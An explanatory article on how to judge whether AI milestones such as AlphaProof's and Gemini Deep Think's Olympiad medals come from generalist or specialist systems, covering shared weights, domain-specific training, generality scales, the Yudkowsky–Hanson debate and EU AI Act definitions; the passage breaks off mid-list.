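# Criteria for classing an AI system as generalist or specialist when reading its milestones

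## What does it mean to call an AI system a generalist, and what depends on it?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system a generalist when it can do many different kinds of tasks, and a specialist when its developers built or trained it for one domain, such as chess or protein structure prediction. This old distinction became more important in practice when AI systems began to reach medal scores in mathematics contests and solve open research problems, because laboratories and newspapers report such milestones as signs of how far AI as a whole has come. Whether a generalist or a specialist achieved a milestone largely determines what readers can conclude from it about AI in law, medicine or engineering.

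Two results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, illustrate the distinction between specialist and generalist systems. In July 2024, a combined system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored 28 of 42 points, at the top of the silver range (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Its main part, AlphaProof, only finds proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. Deep Think is a reasoning mode of Gemini, Google's language model, which also writes code and drafts letters. It worked in ordinary language from the official problem texts, within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version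 of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025).

AlphaProof's score has so little bearing on letters because of how the system was trained. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, pretraining, in which the network learned to predict the next fragment of text across about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematics. Most language models start in the same way, on far more varied text. The next stage was reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. The network attempted millions of problems in Lean, and what worked there was used to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To find a proof, AlphaProof uses tree search. The network proposes several next steps, Lean carries them out, and the search goes deeper along the branches that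 the network rates most highly.

The silver medal therefore supports the conclusion that RL and search can match very good students on problems that can be stated in a language a program checks, provided a laboratory can pay for enough attempts. Similar results are more likely in other checkable work, such as proving that a piece of software has no errors, than in drafting contracts.

The gold medal has broader implications because people already use models of the same family for unrelated work, which could benefit from a gain in reasoning. How much of the gain would carry over is less clear. Luong and Lockhart's team gave this version of Gemini additional reinforcement learning that used theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and some hints on how to approach IMO problems, so part of the gain may be specific to mathematics. The IMO's graders confirmed the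 answers but did not examine the model.

You cannot tell from a score alone whether a generalist or a specialist system earned it. In 2025, OpenAI's model and Gemini both scored 35 points on the same five problems, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Aristotle, Harmonic's system for searching for proofs in Lean, also reached gold level in 2025, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

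### What readers infer from a milestone

Anyone who treats a milestone as evidence about AI in general makes two inferences, often without separating them, and either can be right when the other is wrong. The first is about breadth, that similar ability will appear in other domains. The second is about pace, that it will appear there roughly as fast as it did in mathematics.

There is decent evidence for breadth, at least among language models. The research group Epoch AI collects models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the weighted mix of tests that best explains the variation between models accounts for about half of the variance. That mix gives positive weight to tests as different as science questions, programming and contest mathematics. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found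 a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.68 for pairs in different categories and 0.79 for pairs in the same category. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Two things weaken this. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which pushes the correlations up. The figures also come from language models that can at least attempt a wide range of tests, whereas AlphaProof could attempt hardly any of them. The correlations therefore support the inference about breadth only for generalists.

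Even for generalists, it is unclear why abilities on different tasks rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The Claude models in the data offer a little evidence for the contingent explanation. They did well at tasks that involve operating software but were unexceptional at advanced mathematics, which fits what their developer, Anthropic, had chosen to work on. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the same explanation. If it is right, a generalist's gold medal shows that its developer could probably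 pay to develop similar ability in another field, but doesn't show that the system already has that ability.

The best data on the pace of AI progress come from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human professional would need, that it completes half of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the horizon for science questions, contest mathematics and software at between 50 and 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. These horizon lengths are now out of date, but the unevenness across domains has lasted. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR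 expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

In computer use, the pace of progress was similar but the level of performance was different. In driving, the pace was different too. The driving figures came from Tesla's own driving software, a specialist system, while the others came from language models. This is one data point, and driving differs from mathematics in many other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if classification matters. METR also warns that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through RL, and that benchmark makers may favour domains where progress is about to happen. Both effects would make progress look faster and more uniform than it is.

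Either inference depends on a reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. For a human medallist, the class is earlier medallists, many of whom became leading mathematicians. Readers easily apply the same class to a machine, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why this is a mistake. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have served for other things. A program can reach the same skill through knowledge that its engineers put in, or through practically unlimited training data, and in that case the skill is not evidence of broader ability. In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess required the whole range of rational thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but Chollet writes that neither the program nor the lessons of building it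 carried over to anything except similar board games.

When we call an AI system a generalist or a specialist, we are in effect choosing which class of systems to base our forecasts on. If we class a medal-winning system with Deep Blue, we expect superb performance in one domain and no ability in others, whereas classing the same system with language models leads us to expect improvement across many tests within a few years.

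### Model, system and method

The question is difficult partly because people apply the word "general" to models, systems and methods. A model is a trained neural network, identified by its weights. A system is everything that produced a result: models, search, tools, checkers and human preparation. A method is a procedure for training or search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), shows that one of these can be much more general than another.

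Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, began with a network of random weights $\theta$. Given a board position, it returns a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end. The program then plays against itself. Before each move, a Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet visited often, and from these it derives a better list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. At the end the rules give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce

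$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $(z - v)^2$ penalises wrong forecasts of the result, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$ penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and $c\|\theta\|^2$ keeps the weights small. As the network improves, the search it guides also improves and produces better training targets for the network.

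Nothing in the formula refers to chess. AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the encoding of boards and moves, which follows each game's rules, and the amount of random exploration, which the team scaled to the number of legal moves. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so the weights that play chess contain nothing about Go.

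AlphaZero's method is general across three games, but each model plays only one. Descriptions of AlphaZero tend to omit this distinction. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called it "a single system" in *AlphaZero*, and *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with the first proof that a program can be both general and strong. These descriptions fit the method but not any one model, because the team did not train a single network to play all three games.

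A general method's successes are still evidence that it can work in another domain once somebody has built the environment for it. Hubert and colleagues list work by the AlphaZero family on quantum dynamics, sorting algorithms and matrix multiplication, and AlphaProof is itself a descendant of AlphaZero. As recently as 2019, Chollet wrote that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. Each new application took a new training run, and people had to decide what counted as a move and what counted as success.

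A narrow system can contain a broad model. DeepMind's silver-medal system at the 2024 Olympiad was narrow, in that nobody would have used it for a general task such as answering a letter, but it included Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model. Several problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. For these, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones before attempting a full proof.

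### What AlphaGo Zero showed: Yudkowsky and Hanson

This question was central to an early public dispute. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct forerunner. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and was the strongest version yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, saw it as evidence for his side of a long-running debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that a single AI system might improve so fast that it outstrips the rest of the world.

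As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge of each domain and through special-purpose components that many companies develop and trade, so that no single laboratory pulls far ahead. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero did not fit this picture. It had one neural network and no handcrafted features. Its makers discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and it played better than earlier versions. It passed human level after three days of self-play. Computer Go as a whole had gone from posing no serious challenge to professionals to playing far better than them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky granted that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI". He argued that if even AI with humanlike generality should progress slowly and domain by domain, then a program without that generality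 should not have progressed in this way.

Hanson replied within days that the important question was how fast one system's abilities could grow across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy, and that a Go program covers almost none of that range. Computer science has long had simple, general tools, such as sorting routines and linear regression, that outdo people at particular jobs in many fields, and Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another good one. He agreed that architecture can matter a great deal for a simple tool, but argued that software with broad abilities combines many tools in complicated ways, so the detail matters more than the design of any one part. He thought that finding another tool was little evidence either way, and that the complexity of systems that really are broad, including the human brain, would be better evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin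 Hanson*, he said that large, lumpy innovations that make a big difference to a system's performance would count against his view.

Yudkowsky and Hanson hardly disagreed about AlphaGo Zero itself. Yudkowsky was classifying the method by how much domain knowledge it had needed, while Hanson was classifying the resulting program by how many jobs it could do. AlphaZero, which appeared less than two months later, gave both positions some support, since the method worked on two more games almost unchanged but produced three programs that each played only one game.

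Language models are a fairer test because they are broad. The early ones took over many language tasks that specialised models had dominated, after training on little more than predicting the next word of web text. That looks more like what Yudkowsky expected than what Hanson did. But if we live in the contingent world, where developers need separate data and training for each new ability, then much of the complexity Hanson expected is still present in the training process. The debate has moved from how many parts the program has to how much separate work each ability takes, and there is still little evidence on that question.

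### Four criteria and the systems to sort

Generality comes in degrees. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) framework treats capability and generality separately. The framework classes AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it performs very well in one domain. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality instead of a simple split between narrow and general. Chollet also treats generality as a spectrum.

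A scale of this kind needs results on many tasks. The Levels of AGI framework goes by what a system can do, whatever the process behind it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. That is reasonable when someone has run the system on a wide range of tests. The announcement of a milestone usually covers one, and the reader has to guess at the others from how the developers built the system. Four features of its construction can guide the guess:

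- Shared weights: the network that produced the milestone also performs unlike tasks.
- No domain-specific RL: the developers did not use reinforcement learning on tasks from the milestone's own domain.
- No human translation: the system took the problem as people normally state it, and nobody first rewrote it in a formal language such as Lean.
- No symbolic engine: the result did not depend on a hand-written program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, without learned weights.

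Shared weights are a property of the model, domain-specific RL is a property of its training, and translation and symbolic engines belong to the system. An AI system may therefore count as a generalist by one of these criteria and a specialist by another.

| System | What it is |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof | A network and tree search, trained by RL to find proofs in Lean |
| AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry 2 | A language model that suggests extra points and lines for a geometry problem, paired with a symbolic engine that works out what follows |
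| AlphaEvolve | A search program in which Gemini models propose changes to computer code and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates automatically, decides which to keep |
| Reasoning models, such as Gemini Deep Think | Language models trained, largely by RL, to work through long chains of reasoning before they answer |

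## Do the same weights do other tasks, and how many?

The shared-weights criterion comes closest to what people usually mean by a generalist. A system passes if the network that reached the milestone also performs many unlike tasks without being retrained between them. A single model that proves theorems and drafts contracts passes, but a laboratory that keeps a separate model for each task has two specialists.

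This test leaves less to infer. If the medal-winning weights already draft contracts, anyone with access can find out how well. The test also excludes bundles of separate systems. A company could put a chess program, a translator and a protein predictor behind one chat window, and customers would see a single product, but improving the chess program would not improve the translations. In one network, training on one task can, at least in principle, help with another.

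However, the criterion does not specify which tasks count as different, how many are enough, or how well the network has to do them. With AlphaProof, it is also not obvious which weights should get credit for the milestone.

### The weights behind AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs

The network that finds AlphaProof's proofs is separate from Gemini and fairly small, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Hubert and colleagues describe a network with two halves. One reads the current state of a Lean proof (the available facts and the remaining goals). The other proposes tactics, which are short commands that advance the proof, and a further output estimates how many steps remain. In pretraining, the network went over its 300 billion fragments of code and mathematics about 50 times. It then learned to imitate human provers from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, a public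 library of mathematics in Lean, before the main RL began.

Hubert and colleagues report tests only in formal mathematics. The network may retain some other ability from its pretraining, but it outputs Lean tactics and estimates of difficulty, so it probably could not answer a letter.

Gemini performed supporting tasks for this network. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements for the prover to practise on. At the 2024 Olympiad, the public version of the same model generated 500 candidate answers for each problem that needed one. The prover's quick search refuted 99% and 98% of the wrong answers on two of the problems, but only 7% on the hardest, Problem 6. Gemini also wrote variants of difficult problems for the prover to train on.

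Gemini's contribution at the contest was small but necessary. All three problems that AlphaProof solved required finding an answer before proving it, and Gemini supplied the right answer each time. So one set of weights used to win the medal belongs to a model that also writes code and drafts letters. But those weights found none of the proofs, which make the result impressive. If we classify the system by the network that found the proofs, it is a specialist.

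Even the prover's weights changed between the start of the contest and the medal proofs. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time RL, which is further reinforcement learning on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Given examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants, Gemini writes simpler and more general versions of the target problem, analogies and possible intermediate results. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the prover then goes through the same training loop as before, but on these variants and the original problem, and its proofs and disproofs are used to adjust its weights. Test-time RL took two to three days for each of the three Olympiad problems AlphaProof solved.

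It is hard to tell how much the altered weights contributed. On 258 past Olympiad problems, the fixed network solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip, and 43.7% with 12 hours. Test-time RL solved 58.3%, but used 500 TPU-days per problem, a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour search. If search with the fixed network had kept gaining at the same rate for each doubling of computing, that much more computing would have added about 12 points, compared with the 14.6 that test-time RL added. But search may well have levelled off, and Hubert and colleagues write that test-time RL solves problems that are out of reach for the fixed network.

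"Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning" calls its prover a "generalist" after the main training and calls a copy adapted to one problem a "specialist". It also uses "specialist" for the version of Gemini that translates problems into Lean. These labels make sense within formal mathematics, where the main prover handles both algebra and number theory and the adapted copy concentrates on a single problem. To someone outside mathematics they look reversed, because the generalist only proves theorems, while the translator is derived from a model that can discuss nearly any subject. Both usages are correct relative to a set of tasks, so a reader who meets the word "generalist" in a technical paper should check which set it refers to.

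When a model's weights change, it makes more sense to ask what the adapted copy can still do than to count it as a new model. Counting every change as a new model seems too strict, because a chat model would then become a new system whenever its developer updated it, and AlphaProof's share of the silver medal would belong to short-lived networks adapted to particular problems. Hubert and colleagues do not report whether those networks got worse at other problems.

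### Counting tasks

If we judge the main prover, we could count three tasks, because it proves statements in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. We could also count one task, proving Lean statements, or count each theorem as a separate task.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, show that this problem affects any count of uses. In their example, the use of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform could be labelled "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text). Under the broadest label, "social media", the model looks very general, but so does routine software that every platform contains, such as the code that encrypts messages, which has even more uses. Under the narrowest, "next-token prediction", a language model has only one use.

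Weighting uses by their value does not help much. According to a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft privately defined AGI as a system that brings in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who cite the document, point out that by this standard Google's advertising algorithms and Aladdin, the investment software of the asset manager BlackRock, are probably more general than any language model.

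El-Mhamdi and colleagues classify systems by the number of tasks that outside users can ask them to perform, and admit that this is not fully rigorous. Its advantage is that users can see it. A company's recommendation algorithm may have trillions of parameters and still count as specialised, because it offers only recommendations. AlphaProof also counts as specialised, because it offers only proofs and disproofs of Lean statements. But a chat model also has one basic function, continuing text, and is general only if we count the things people ask for in that text. We then have to decide how finely to divide those requests into tasks, which was the original problem.

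How domains are divided matters less for systems at the extremes, such as AlphaProof and Gemini, because Gemini is broader under any sensible description. The difficult cases are models trained in several neighbouring fields, such as mathematics, programming and physics, which could count as one domain or as many.

### Attempts to fix a scale

Several researchers have tried to replace the count with something more stable. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, by Morris and colleagues, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. This can be written as

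$$B(\tau) = \left|\{\, t \in T : p(t) \ge \tau \,\}\right|$$

where $T$ is a list of tasks, $p(t)$ is the system's performance on task $t$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The formula makes plain that breadth depends on two choices. A longer or more finely divided list raises the number, and a higher threshold lowers it. The same model can be broad at the level of a beginner and narrow at the level of an expert.

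Morris and colleagues set $\tau$ by comparison with people. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* summarises the scheme, a "competent" system performs as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. They define $T$ much less precisely. A system is "narrow" if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaProof is clearly narrow, but there is a wide gap between the two categories. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third category between them, "broad", for diverse and complex tasks across several domains.

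*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with making generality explicit, but notes that no established procedure governs changes to its levels or benchmarks, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote it. That laboratory, Google DeepMind, also built AlphaProof and Gemini, so it has an interest in where they fall on the scale. Nobody can yet fill in the formula properly because, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* observes, existing benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

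Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer finer steps. Leaving out a zero grade for systems that can do nothing, their scale runs as follows.

| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
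| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None given |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

AlphaProof fits G.2 if algebra and number theory count as different tasks, and G.1 if proving Lean statements counts as one task. The scale's example of G.2 is a system that plays several board games. AlphaZero's method fits that description, but each network it produced plays only one game and would be G.1. The scale also distinguishes poorly between recent milestones. It gives ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade, although ChatGPT-3.5 could only reply to messages and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a computer.

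#### Generality as a pattern of failure

Another approach is to look at which tasks a system fails. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which we think of as general for multiplication even though it cannot multiply numbers with more digits than it can hold. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would seem specialised, even if it got as many answers right, because its failures would depend on the kind of problem rather than the difficulty.

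To make this measurable they borrow item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a system solves a problem is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the problem's difficulty, and $a$ is the problem's discrimination, or how sharply it separates able systems from less able ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo add a fourth quantity, generality, which belongs to the system and mirrors discrimination. It is high when the system solves nearly all problems up to some difficulty and few beyond it. It is low when successes and failures are scattered across easy and hard problems.

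AlphaProof does not look very general by this measure, even within Olympiad mathematics. In 2024 it solved Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants managed, but failed both combinatorics problems. On past Olympiad problems its best scores were 75.7% in number theory, 72.6% in algebra and 20.3% in combinatorics. Its failures correlate with subject at least as much as with difficulty. However, combinatorics may be harder for a system that works in Lean. The main weakness of the approach is that difficulty is not a fixed property of a problem. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimate it from the results of a particular set of systems on a particular set of problems, and warn that all their indicators may change when either set does.

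Someone still has to choose the set of problems, but the exact number matters less. If the set includes easy tasks of another kind that the model fails, ten versions of a task it can do will not hide those failures.

#### Generality as efficient learning

Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its developers built in and how much experience it had, rather than lengthen the list of tasks it is tested on. Developers who know what is on the list can train for each task or build in knowledge that helps with it. A model that passes a thousand familiar tests may therefore be no better at a new one than a model that passes ten.

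He distinguishes degrees of generalization. Local generalization is handling new examples of known tasks, as an image classifier does with new photographs of cats. Broad generalization covers a category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization over the range of things that people do.

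AlphaProof's Olympiad result falls near the lower end. The team froze the system before the problems were released, so the problems were new, but they were of a familiar type. Test-time RL is a form of skill acquisition, and it shows that the network can learn about a problem it could not solve at first. However, this learning is inefficient because it takes hundreds of thousands of practice variants for one problem.

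Chollet's efficiency measure captures what people want to know about the long-run potential of AI better than a count of tasks does. It is harder to apply to a milestone, because it requires knowing what the system was exposed to in training, and outsiders usually do not know this. The shared-weights criterion only requires running the model. The two can also give opposite results. A model that does many tasks because its developer paid to train it separately on each would easily pass the shared-weights test, but Chollet would not call it very intelligent.

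#### Are people the right yardstick?

Morris and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Chollet all measure breadth against what people can do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that this is a mistake because people are specialists. They say evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, and we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him. They would judge AI by how fast it learns useful new tasks, whether or not people can do them. Chollet's proposal is similar but keeps human intelligence as the benchmark.

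Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both points can be true, and neither much affects how milestones are used. Someone who wants to know whether a medal in mathematics has consequences for medicine or law is asking about human work, so what matters is breadth across human tasks, even if those are a small part of all possible tasks.

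The second argument from Goldfeder and colleagues, which matters more here, is that a system with limited capacity will do better if it concentrates on one task, so the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm is best for every problem. But the theorem assumes that all possible problems carry equal weight. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had already pointed out that this does not hold for benchmarks and games made for humans, where some systems are better overall. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention negative transfer, in which training on one task damages performance on another. This does happen, but how often is an empirical question, and the results in mathematics are not encouraging for specialists. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof earned 21 points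 with days of computing, and AlphaGeometry 2, a specialist in geometry, brought the total to 28. A year later, the broader Gemini Deep Think scored 35 on its own within the time limit. The comparison is rough because the problems were different and Deep Think had had extra training in mathematics.

A broad model may be able to match specialists if it develops specialised parts internally. Some language models already process each query with only a subset of their parameters. In such a model, queries about a theorem and a contract may use partly different weights in the same network. A user would notice no difference, but it is less safe to assume that progress on theorems helps with contracts.

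### Two rules already in use

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes duties on companies that put a "general-purpose AI model" on the EU market. Article 3(63) defines this as a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Like the shared-weights criterion, this definition applies to models rather than whole systems.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid counting tasks altogether, on the grounds that no precise list is feasible. Instead, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

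- Its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data.
- It can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

A model that meets both conditions is presumed to be general-purpose, but it is not if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission gives the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech. A smaller model is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. A chess model does not meet the conditions because it generates no language.

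AlphaProof is a surprisingly close case. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. The half of the network that reads processed about 12 trillion fragments in pretraining, counting repetitions, and the half that writes produced about 3 trillion. If the parameters divide evenly between the halves, that gives

$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{23}$$

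operations, just over the threshold. An uneven division could put the figure anywhere between about $0.5 \times 10^{23}$ and $2.2 \times 10^{23}$. The main RL, at about 80,000 TPU-days, would take the total clearly past the line even if the chips ran at a twentieth of their rated speed. As for the second condition, the prover writes Lean tactics, and the European Commission counts code as text.

AlphaProof probably meets both conditions and, like the transcription model, falls outside the category only because it does a single task, which is proving theorems. AlphaZero's chess network, a predecessor with a very similar design, would have been excluded from the start. The Act also exempts models that companies use only for research before putting them on the market, which may settle AlphaProof's legal position without any judgement about breadth.

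Companies can easily estimate whether a model meets the computing threshold, but the Commission itself calls the threshold an imperfect proxy. In cases like AlphaProof's, the classification depends on the exception, and therefore on what "significant generality" means. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, 2025) points out that the term remains undefined. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

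According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The rule allocates legal responsibility and was not written for test-time RL, but it is a rough guide to when altered weights amount to a new model. Even the most compute-intensive setting that Hubert and colleagues report, 500 TPU-days per problem, uses less than 1% of the computing that went into AlphaProof's main RL, so by this standard the adapted copies are still AlphaProof.

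*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) takes the opposite approach and names the tasks a system must do. Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events, so its questions need conditions that someone can check. The tasks include mathematics problems from the American university entrance exam, the SAT, and Winograd schema questions, which require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The system must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

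The question requires a single "unified" system to do all of this. The system should be integrated enough, for example, to describe its reasoning on an exam problem or to identify objects while it plays. A collection of subsystems, each specialised for one task, does not qualify.

AlphaProof fails on its own because it cannot answer a question in ordinary language or play a video game. Adding Gemini would help with the exam questions, but Gemini would then be the one answering them, and the combination would look like the kind of assembly the clause is meant to exclude. The clause is not quite the same as the shared-weights criterion, however, because the test is how integrated the behaviour is. Using one network for all the tasks is the most obvious way to pass, but a system of two networks might also qualify if one could report accurately on what the other was doing.

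The Metaculus question is clear because it names its tasks, but the list is short and public, so systems can be trained for it, as Chollet warns. The question even permits training on other collections of mathematics problems, as long as they are distinct from SAT exams. The Commission's rule has no list of tasks, which makes it harder to train for but also harder to apply.

### Breadth in the GPT-6 family

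OpenAI's GPT-6 models are a good current test of the criterion because people have tried them on very different tasks. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 first appeared in July 2025. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

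AlphaProof could not have attempted the second test. A model family that does well at both mathematics and robot control has the kind of breadth the shared-weights criterion is meant to detect. Good scores in mathematics and programming are much weaker evidence of breadth, because the two fields are closely related.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are separate releases and probably have different weights. Strictly speaking, then, these results show breadth in a family of models, but the criterion applies to one model at a time. GPT-6.2 Astra probably kept its predecessor's mathematical ability, and running it on FrontierMath would show whether it did.

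The two scores also fit Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's picture of uneven ability. If most people would find the ten robot tasks easy, a family that solves nearly all of the mathematics but fails 39 of 100 attempts with the robot is still some way from being general in their sense, at least when we measure difficulty by what people find hard. If we instead measure it by what is hard for AI systems, controlling a body may be more difficult than the mathematics.

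## Was the system trained by reinforcement learning in the domain of its milestone?

By this criterion, a system counts as a generalist only if its developers did not use RL on tasks from its milestone's domain. If a laboratory trains a model on millions of mathematics problems and it then wins a mathematics medal, the medal mostly shows that the training worked. It is weak evidence of ability in law or medicine, where the model may not have had similar training. A model that wins the medal without such training must be relying on abilities it gained from other training, which are more likely to be useful in other domains.

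This criterion depends on how a network acquired one particular skill. Gemini can fail it despite easily meeting the shared-weights criterion, which depends on what a network can do.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof is the clearest case of domain-specific RL. Hubert and colleagues treat theorem proving as a game for one player. The state is how far the Lean proof has got, and an action is a tactic, which Lean either rejects or carries out, producing a new state. Each tactic earns a reward of −1. If the proof is complete at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is

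$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} (-1) = -(T - t)$$

or minus the number of tactics still needed, so the network learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proofs, only the longest branch counts. A split into branches of three and seven steps scores −7, while a split into two branches of five scores −5. This encourages the prover to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

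A theorem prover needs new statements to train on, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. People have written few problems in Lean, so the training set consisted of about 3,500 of those and about 80 million statements that Gemini had translated into Lean. Many translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove.

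The main training repeats three steps:

1. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides at random whether the prover should try to prove or disprove it. It favours statements that are new or that the prover solves only some of the time.
2. The prover searches until it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, or until it runs out of computing. Its allowance grows with the number of recent failures on that statement.
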